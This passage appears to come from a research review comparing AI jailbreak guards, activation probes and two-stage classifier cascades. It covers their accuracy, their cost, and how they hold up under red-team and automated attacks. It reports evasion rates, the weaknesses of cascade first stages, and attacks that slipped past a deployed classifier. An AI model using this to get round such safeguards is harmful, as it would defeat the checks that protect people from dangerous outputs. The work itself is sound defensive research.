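The detector's F1 of 0 was also partly due to its threshold, which must have been fixed, although the paper describes each F1 as the best that any threshold could give. Half of JailbreakBench's 200 prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7. The detector ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its scores contained a weak signal that was lost at that threshold.

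GuardNet combines three small networks with 47 million parameters in total. Neves and colleagues argue that varied training examples and a well-chosen threshold matter more than size. On their own 50 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased GuardNet's F1 from 77 to 92. On JailbreakBench, its F1 was 71.4, less than five points above the score for flagging every prompt, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

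The two best scores on JailbreakBench, 82.8 and 80.7, came from general language models with 7.2 and 8 billion parameters. A third general model, with 7.6 billion, scored 42.8. This is weak evidence that larger models do better, because the gap between the best and worst large models was wider than the gap between the best one and GuardNet.

### Prompt Guard under adaptive attack

Most of these tests are static, even when the prompts are new. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tests three adaptive attacks against a chat model and its guard together. It compares Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, with the much larger Llama Guard, which used about seven times as much memory. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each guard let through to an 8-billion-parameter chat model.

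| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (generated prompts) | 93% | 46% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (generated prompts) | 0% | 56% |
| X-Teaming (conversations) | 0% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 61% |

The small guard was nearly useless against TAP but perfect against the other two attacks. On average, it let through half as many prompts as the larger Llama Guard. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.9% across four sets, compared with 1.4% for Llama Guard.

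Prompt Guard was just as uneven on fixed attacks. It let through none of a set of handwritten jailbreaks, but it let through 94% of prompts that split a request into harmless-looking parts and all of a set of multilingual requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to its training data. A guard that has learned to recognise particular forms of attack will stop those reliably but miss others. An operator can't rely on the 31% average, because an attacker who finds a form that works will keep using it.

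A prompt that gets past the guard model can still fail to jailbreak the chat model. The chat model itself refused most of the TAP prompts and gave harmful answers to 14% of them, with or without Prompt Guard.

### Adding robustness to an 8-billion-parameter guard

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, asked whether a little training could repair a large guard that attacks easily deceive. They left the guard's own parameters unchanged and added small networks called adapters. The main one corrects the vectors that represent the tokens:

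corrected x = x + γ × Δ(x).

Here x is a token's vector, Δ is a small two-layer network, and γ is a number that starts at or very near zero, so the guard behaves almost as before until training adjusts Δ and γ. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, Δ has about 4.2 million parameters (2 × 4,096 × 512). Further adapters adjust attention in some of the later layers. Together, all the adapters add less than 0.1% to the guard's parameters and about 2% to its running time.

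Lv and colleagues trained the adapters on 600 examples, half of them attacked. They then tested the guard with 12 attacks, using 100 examples per attack from each of three datasets. The table shows the results for Llama Guard 3, averaged over the 12 attacks.

| Dataset | Under attack, original guard | Under attack, with adapters | Unaltered text, original guard | Unaltered text, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
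| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy on altered text rises from at most 5% to about 95%, while accuracy on unaltered text falls by 8 points. This fits BeaverTails best, since on AdvBench the original guard was already right on 22% of altered text. The original guard scored perfectly on unaltered text because the researchers kept a label only if that guard, OpenAI's moderation service and a human agreed. The paper gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from flagging more text.

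The original guard's scores show that 8 billion parameters are not enough to make a guard robust. Training changed its behaviour under attack while its size stayed almost the same. Instructions can also change how a model behaves under attack. When Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model to grade prompts for harm, it let through 2.5% of jailbreak prompts with worked examples in its instructions and 70.3% without them.

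Neither result shows that a small guard would gain as much, because the adapters and the instructions both rely on what a large model has already learned. Lv and colleagues say that guards with limited capacity benefit most, but they base this on Llama Guard 2, which they call smaller although it also has 8 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues provide better evidence that small models can learn to resist a known attack, since some of the text classifiers they trained have only 7.6 million parameters.

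The gain may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. The 300 attacked training examples came from the same three datasets as the test. The 12 test attacks add suffixes, replace words or rewrite sentences, and the training examples covered all three kinds. Lv and colleagues do not say whether or how they kept the training examples out of the test. Even among these familiar kinds of attack, two that rewrite whole sentences remained the most successful on AdvBench, where the guard with adapters was right 73% and 66% of the time against them.

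## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: one training recipe at several sizes

Comparisons of published guards cannot isolate the effect of size, but Anthropic's researchers came closer by training jailbreak classifiers of five sizes on the same examples. Larger classifiers did better, especially on kinds of attack absent from the training data. But the size of the underlying model mattered far more than the number of parameters trained. A probe on the largest model did as well as a standalone classifier that takes many times more compute to run. Anthropic's deployed system runs such a probe on every exchange and a larger classifier on about one in 18. Human testers rarely defeated this system, but an automated attack later evaded the deployed classifier almost every time.

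### Five sizes, one set of examples

The training recipe comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). It starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and reword these examples and put them into known jailbreak formats. Finally, they fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

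Sharma and colleagues applied the recipe to models of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same settings and amount of training data. Unlike most comparisons of published guards, theirs measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Recall rose consistently with size. Among classifiers that read prompts, larger ones also lost less recall when the attacks used techniques absent from the training data. A test on familiar attacks would therefore understate the small classifiers' disadvantage. This supports the suspicion about compact guards, although the attacks were static.

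Classifiers that read the main model's answers did better on the new attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new technique can make the prompts unfamiliar without making the answers unfamiliar. Some of the new attacks also made the main model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

In a follow-up paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same family of models on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Running the four smaller models takes about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as running the largest.

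One set of harmful test prompts had about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, disguised with a mix of familiar and new techniques. The other had 2,500 prompts that red-teamers (people who attack a system at its developer's invitation) had used to get harmful answers from a different Claude model. Many of the harmless test prompts only sounded dangerous, so false-positive rates were probably higher than they would be with ordinary users.

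### Scoring at low false-positive rates

A classifier that reads all of a company's traffic is usable only if it rarely flags harmless messages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. In the usual measure, the area under the whole curve on a linear scale, rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

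The choice of scale can reverse a ranking, as these two invented classifiers show.

| | Recall at false-positive rates of 0.1–1% | Recall at 1–10% | Average, ordinary scale | Average, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60% | 90% | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier B | 75% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

Classifier A wins on the ordinary scale, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms should choose B.

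### One retrained layer and a probe

Besides the five standalone classifiers, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built detectors that reuse the largest model's computation. For one, they retrained only the model's last layer, and the others were linear probes. The table lists the detectors from best to worst on the logarithmic score.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the largest model's | Performance |
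|---|---|---|
| Largest model, fully retrained | 100% | Best |
| Largest model, last layer retrained | about 4% | Close to the best, and level with or slightly above the 25% classifier |
| Standalone classifier | 25% | |
| Standalone classifier | 9% | |
| Probe with a moving average | about 0.1% | Between the 9% and 2% classifiers |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
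| Standalone classifier | 2% | |
| Standalone classifier | 0.6% | |
| Probe with a plain average | about 0.1% | Below the smallest classifier |

The figures for the retrained layer and the two cheapest probes are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the architecture of its models.

The two cheapest probes differ only in how they combine scores from different parts of a prompt. Averaging over the whole prompt lets a long harmless text drown out a short harmful passage. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. The moving-average probe instead updates a running score at each token,

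new score = 0.5 × (score of this token) + 0.5 × (previous running score),

and reports the highest value the running score reaches. After three harmful tokens in a row it is already at 0.875, however long the prompt. Two probes that read the same model at nearly the same cost can therefore perform very differently.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, but any gain over retraining a single layer was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The number of retrained parameters therefore did not limit these detectors. They benefited from what the large model had learned before it was trained to detect jailbreaks.

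That benefit did not appear on prompts like those in the training set, where the partly retrained models had errors as large as those of much smaller models. But they did far better than those small models on the test, which included new techniques and human attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues conclude that the larger base model helps a detector generalise to unfamiliar examples. A developer who checked only prompts resembling the training data would have seen no reason to use the larger model.

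### What the comparison leaves open

Nobody attacked these detectors directly. The red-teamers whose prompts appear in the test were attacking Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the probes or the small classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Direct attacks might also change the ranking by size. The results cover only prompts about biological weapons.

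The five models had the same examples for safety training, but each had been pretrained on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters. Howe and colleagues' Pythia models, by contrast, all had the same pretraining data. Some of the larger Claude models' advantage may therefore come from pretraining on more text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that longer training or distillation might favour small models.

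Sharma and colleagues' work suggests that better training can make up for a smaller model. Their prototype used classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about 44% of user traffic. They then improved the training data and the thresholds, and switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new classifiers refused about 1.7% of traffic and also let through fewer attacks from a sample that red-teamers had sent to the prototype. The attack comparison favours the new classifiers, because the red-teamers had been trying to defeat the old ones, but the drop in refusals is still large.

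### A probe against two small classifiers

Anthropic returned to probes in January 2026, when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with two standalone classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used as training data. The larger standalone classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size. The probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. Each of the three was set to flag 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations.

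The probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, lower than the smaller classifier's and almost as low as the larger one's. False-positive rates were equal on ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the standalone classifiers did. It might compare less favorably if the rates were matched on scientific requests.

The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Google's openly available Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe's figure excludes the work of producing the activations, which the main model computes anyway. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes (2026)* examines how a probe's error falls as the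 model it reads grows.

How the researchers trained the probe mattered a great deal. It has to produce a score after every token, so that the system can stop an answer midway, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the probe's raw score z over 16 tokens and gave each position t in the exchange the weight

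w_t = exp(z_t) / (the sum of exp(z) over all positions).

If the probe scores a harmless opening at −4 and a harmful passage at +3, a position in the harmful passage counts about 1,100 (e^7) times as much as one in the opening. Training then concentrates on the positions the probe scores highest, which in a harmless exchange are its worst false alarms. More attacks succeeded when the averaging, the weighting or both were removed, even though the number of parameters stayed the same. Training on another classifier's probabilities instead of plain labels made little difference.

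### Why two different detectors work well together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also combined the detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their raw scores. The best pair was the probe and the larger standalone classifier, which did much better together than either did alone. Pairing the two standalone classifiers helped only a little, even though the smaller one takes far more compute to run than the probe.

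Averaging two detectors' scores helps little when both miss the same attacks. Suppose an exchange is flagged when its average score is above 0. If both detectors give an attack −1, the average is −1 and the attack gets through. If one gives it −1 and the other +3, the average is +1 and the attack is flagged. Across the 7,000 exchanges, the probe and the larger standalone classifier ranked exchanges by suspiciousness less similarly than the two standalone classifiers did, as measured by the rank correlation of their scores.

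The likely reason is that the two standalone classifiers work in much the same way. Both are language models that process the text separately from the main model, and both learned from the same kind of data. The probe instead uses the activations of the main model, which writes the answer. But the probe also differs from the classifiers in its form and training objective, so we cannot tell from the correlations which difference makes its errors different, or whether a probe on a smaller model would complement the classifier equally well.

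### From how large to how often

The average cost per exchange of a two-stage system, or cascade, is

cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage,

where f is the share of exchanges that the cheap first stage passes on to the expensive second stage. Almost all traffic is harmless, so f depends mainly on how often the first stage is suspicious of harmless exchanges.

Anthropic's first cascade used the two standalone classifiers. If the larger one uses 1 unit of compute, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit. The smaller one passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. In the production system, the probe replaces the smaller classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

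An operator with a single guard must decide how large a model to run on every message, but a cascade can include a large classifier if few exchanges need it. With the same total compute as the first cascade, the probe-based system could use a second stage that requires almost eight times as much compute.

The first stage can also flag much more traffic than a guard that works alone, because a false alarm uses some extra computation but does not by itself lead to a refusal. In a month-long trial, the production system refused 0.05% of traffic, while its probe sent 110 times as much to the second stage. A detector that would miss many attacks at a threshold strict enough for refusals may catch nearly all of them at the looser threshold a first stage can use.

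In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests, some cascades were slightly more accurate than their second stage alone. A cascade refuses a harmless prompt only if both stages flag it, and the stages tend to make different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than correct detections.

### Twenty-one successes in 1.7 million attempts

To see how its classifiers hold up under adaptive attack, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack four systems in turn:

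- The last-generation system has one classifier for prompts and another for answers.
- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
- The two-stage cascade uses the two standalone classifiers.
- The production system uses the probe, followed by the probe and a classifier together.

The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table shows their counts with 95% intervals, calculated as if the discoveries were independent and occurred at a constant rate.

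| System | Protected model | Computation (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
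| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the intervals all overlap. If the last-generation and production systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the production system. Finding a second vulnerability there would have doubled its rate and put it above the rates of the two systems before it. The true uncertainty is even larger, because red-teamers learn from their attempts and one person may find several related attacks.

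Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat firmer evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had the same true rate, the last-generation system would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. All three newer systems read prompts and answers together, so the improvement may come more from what the classifiers read than from their size.

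But conditions changed between campaigns. The systems protected three different models, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made the red-teamers more effective, which makes the cascades' low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes.

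The time needed to find an attack is similarly mixed evidence. Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and red-teamers estimated that these took 27 hours each to find, on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The bounty programme produced none against either cascade. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not get answers to all eight questions.

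Paying people to attack a system also reveals only the attacks they can find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The five vulnerabilities found in 569,000 queries were therefore a poor guide to what the strongest attackers could do.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their original classifiers. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The production system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the first cascade, which may account for part of its lower vulnerability rate.

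### The first stage as the weak point

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so the cascade cannot catch a larger share of attacks than the first stage does. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. If an attacker finds a disguise that cuts the first stage's rate to 40%, the cascade catches at most 40%, even with a perfect second stage.

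The suspicion about compact guards also applies to the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage only slightly worse on ordinary data could give attackers a large advantage if it is easier to fool. Some of their cascades looked better than the second stage alone when results were averaged over fixed attacks, but such an average would not reveal this problem.

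The production system has some protection against this. Its cheap first stage reads the activations of a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker also has to lower the probe's score a long way, because the threshold for calling the second stage is so loose. If the exchange does reach the second stage, the final score is

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

Because the probe has a large weight, its high harm score can outweigh the classifier's when an attack causes the classifier to wrongly give a low score. But an attack can also make the probe's score so low that it cancels out a correct high score from the classifier, even if the exchange still reaches the second stage.

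Anthropic argues that probes are harder to deceive than a model's final output because internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate. That is in tension with a warning from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that a probe is part of the model under attack. Red-teaming of the production system favours Anthropic's view, but it found only one vulnerability and included no campaign against the probe alone, so it hardly settles the matter.

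### The deployed classifiers since January 2026

The strongest evidence against the deployed classifiers came in May 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities (2026)* tested jailbreaks on protected versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using 25 harmful biology prompts. One automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on 92–100% of the prompts, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance. Even the lowest result, 23 of 25 prompts, implies with high confidence that the true evasion rate is above 70%.

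This is compatible with one success in 198,000 human queries. The human figure counts every query, including failures on the way to a working attack, while the automated figure measures how often an attack works once developed. An operator needs both numbers, because an attacker willing to put a lot of effort into finding an attack cares mainly about the automated figure. The test did not vary the classifier's size, so it cannot show whether a larger one would have resisted.

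Attacks that need fewer resources have had much less success. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' models for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tried 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts had chosen. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

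| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

None of the 1,000 random combinations worked on Claude Opus 4.8 either, which suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would. But Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to their target, including the one that had evaded the biology classifier in May. They also tested each model with all its safeguards in place, so Claude's result can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

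The record since then consists mostly of adjustments rather than controlled tests. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch in June, and according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could help settle such disputes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after US export controls, a new classifier blocked the technique behind those controls in over 99% of cases. This result shows how well a classifier can learn to stop one known attack, but it is little evidence of how well it would stop new ones.

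Anthropic has also kept changing how many harmless requests it is willing to block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. For the cyber classifiers of Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

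A cautious threshold disrupts users less if the response to a flag is milder. When Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Anthropic, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer rather than none. This applies the logic of the cascade, in which a mistaken flag does little harm, to the final verdict. Even so, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

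## How the error of activation probes falls as the model they read grows

Anthropic's deployed probe reads a very large model, so its results don't show how well a similar probe would do on a small one. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Yuchen Wu of the University of Washington and Jerry Wei of Anthropic trained probes on 20 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes that read larger models made fewer errors in every model family and on every task. But Wu and Wei did not attack the probes, so their results show how well probes recognise harm disguised in familiar ways.

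Wu and Wei define a probe's error as

E = 1 − AUROC,

where AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. On a harm task, E is the probability that the probe gives a random harmless example a higher score than a random harmful one (a tie counts as half). Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 0.

### Why public safety sets would not do

A dataset can show how error falls only if it is hard enough that a probe starts near chance and large enough that the probe eventually stops improving. Wu and Wei tried 26 public safety datasets and found none suitable. On 14 of them they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and short phrases in a text without a language model, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. On seven of the 14, a probe reading the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only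 32 labelled examples. None of the 14 had enough data to extend the curve much past 30,000 labels.

Other researchers have reported similarly high scores. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a probe with an F1 of 99 out of 100 on WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful prompts and jailbreaks, so a better probe could score only slightly higher.

Such scores can be misleading. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on public harmful and harmless prompts, and the probes classified more than 98% of similar test prompts correctly. A classifier that only counted words usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". On one set of prompts, the accuracy of a probe reading the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, so it wrongly flagged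 about four in five of the harmless rewrites.

Using a larger model does little to keep a probe from learning the wrong patterns from its training examples. When Wang and colleagues tested probes on harmful prompts from a source absent from training, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 29% and the one on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 13%. Some of these misses may come from a threshold that suited only the training data.

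### Pairs that differ in a few words

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of paired examples. The two examples in each pair differ only in the words that decide the label.

| Task | What the pair shares | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A sentence about a person or thing | A true or false answer |
| Sycophancy | A user's claim and an assistant's agreement | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy violation | A prompt, or a prompt and its answer | The policy clause to check it against |
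| General harm | Most of a request's wording | The words that make it harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | A jailbreak wrapper | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | A document, email or tool output | The instruction hidden inside it |

For the general harm task, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections in the style of an ordinary user, then wrote a similar but harmless request for each. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing banknotes at home that could pass as real, and the harmless one is about printing stage money. Half of the pairs differ by seven words or fewer.

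Some word cues remained after editing. In the pairs Claude first wrote, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. Editing cut this difference to 7,377, or about 1.4% of the pairs. A separate check flagged the labels of 5.3% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept those pairs. These flaws are small compared with those of public datasets on which word counts alone give good results.

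The jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks mostly reuse these requests. The jailbreak wrappers are 257 public templates and four simple encodings, and the injected documents follow 65 patterns from public benchmarks. Every example in both tasks ends with the same refusal, so the assistant's answer doesn't reveal the label.

### The size law

The main experiments used the probe design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed for Anthropic's production system, which reads every layer and scores every token. Wu and Wei trained it on ten amounts of data, from 32 to a million labels, and tested it on 36,000 examples per task. With a million labels, its error followed a power law:

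E(N) = A × N^(−α).

N is the number of parameters, in billions, in the model the probe reads. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls as the model grows.

On the truth task, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The fitted α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large (2^(1/0.22)). That factor ranges from 18 to 32 within one standard error of α (0.02).

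The three tasks closest to a guard model's work have very different slopes. The table gives the constants for Qwen2.5 and the errors they imply at the two ends of the range of model sizes.

| Task | A | α | Increase in size that halves the error | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 5.4 times | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 28 times | 0.20 | 0.07 |
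| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 39 times | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Going from the largest model to the smallest adds about 13 points of error on jailbreaks and 6 on plain requests, which fits the suspicion about compact guards. The relative increase, however, is larger on plain requests, where the error is multiplied by almost eight, than on jailbreaks, where it is multiplied by less than three. The increase in points is the more useful measure for an operator who cares about the number of mistakes. On prompt injection, that increase is about the same as on plain requests.

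### What the model has to understand

The encodings may account for much of the jailbreak error. One test example in five is encoded. A probe that ranked all the plain examples perfectly but gave every encoded one the same score would have an error of 0.02 if that score lay between those of the harmful and harmless plain examples, and 0.18 if it lay above or below all of them.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested their probes separately on text encoded in five ciphers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could not read, and AUROC was about 0.60. When they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers but did not retrain the probes, AUROC rose to as much as 0.99, because a probe can detect only what the model it reads has worked out.

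This gives a probe on the main model an advantage over a small separate guard, which may miss a disguised request that the main model can interpret. If the main model cannot interpret the request, the probe will miss it, but the model is also unlikely to give a useful answer.

### How many labels the probe needs

With few labels, a probe performs close to chance whatever model it reads. As labels accumulate, its error falls towards the floor E(N) that the size law gives. Wu and Wei describe the whole curve as

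E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is a constant for the task and model family. The last fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It is one half when D equals B/√N. Making the model four times as large therefore reduces this fraction as much as doubling the labels does, and it lowers the floor as well.

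For truth probes on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels and the 7-billion version of the model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the floor is 0.095 and the remaining fraction is 0.11. The predicted error is therefore 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or 0.14.

When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, covering half the distance took 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters and 240 at 72 billion. The number did not fall steadily between those sizes, as it took only about 1,000 labels at 3 billion parameters but 2,100 at 7 billion. The formula with a single B does not capture such differences. On the truth task, it is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

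B is 2,135 for jailbreaks but only 111 for prompt injection and 112 for general harm, so probes learn the latter two tasks from far fewer examples. The formula fits these two tasks less well because their error falls more gradually than it predicts. The next table compares the tasks more directly, using the measured curves to show how many labels the probe needed to reach an error of 0.10.

| Task | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
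|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | Not reached | 8,200 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Jailbreak | Not reached | Not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |

On jailbreaks, no probe on a Qwen2.5 model below 14 billion parameters reached an error of 0.10, even with a million labels. For this kind of probe and this model family, a large enough model was necessary, and more data did not make up for a smaller one. The result does not extend to a small guard model whose developer trains all of its parameters, because Wu and Wei left the models they probed unchanged, and full training can change what a small model represents.

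The laws also predict results for models outside the fit. When fitted to a family's smaller models, the size law predicted the error of the next larger one to within 25% in 72% of cases. Assuming no improvement was that accurate in 49% of cases. Extrapolating to much larger models is riskier, because most of these tests went up by only one size.

### Size is partly a stand-in for training

Larger models gave lower errors in all 30 combinations of task and family, and *Caught in the Act* (2025) found the same trend for deception probes. The size of the benefit varied widely, however. On the truth task, doubling the model cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. The Ministral slope is unreliable because it comes from three models that span only 3 to 14 billion parameters. Estimates over narrow ranges can vary a lot. For example, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 between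 pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes.

A probe on a newer model can also match one on a much larger, older model. Based on the fitted lines, a probe on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has a truth error of about 0.055, roughly the same as a probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Wu and Wei also tested a simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, on saved copies of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, from different points in training. Its truth error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 for the finished model, although the model's size did not change. Model size is therefore only a rough guide to what a probe can find. The same caution applies to Anthropic's earlier comparison of five classifiers, because the larger models had also been trained on more text.

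### One hundred thousand weights on seven billion parameters

The all-layer probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 100,352 weights, one for each of 3,584 activations in each of 28 layers. It has far fewer parameters than the smallest published guards, but it cannot work without the model it reads, which has about 76,000 times as many parameters as the probe.

The computation a probe requires depends on whether the operator is already running the model it reads. If the model is answering the user anyway, the probe adds almost no computation, which is why *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats reused activations as a less computationally demanding alternative to a second language model. An operator who runs the 7-billion-parameter model only to feed the probe uses as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter guard would.

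The probe's own size seems to matter least of these three measures of capacity. It grows with the model, from 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 to 655,360 on the largest, so it could explain part of the size law. But when Wu and Wei replaced the simple last-token probe with small neural networks that read the same layer, the largest of these networks lowered AUROC on the truth task by an average of only 0.001 across 13 models.

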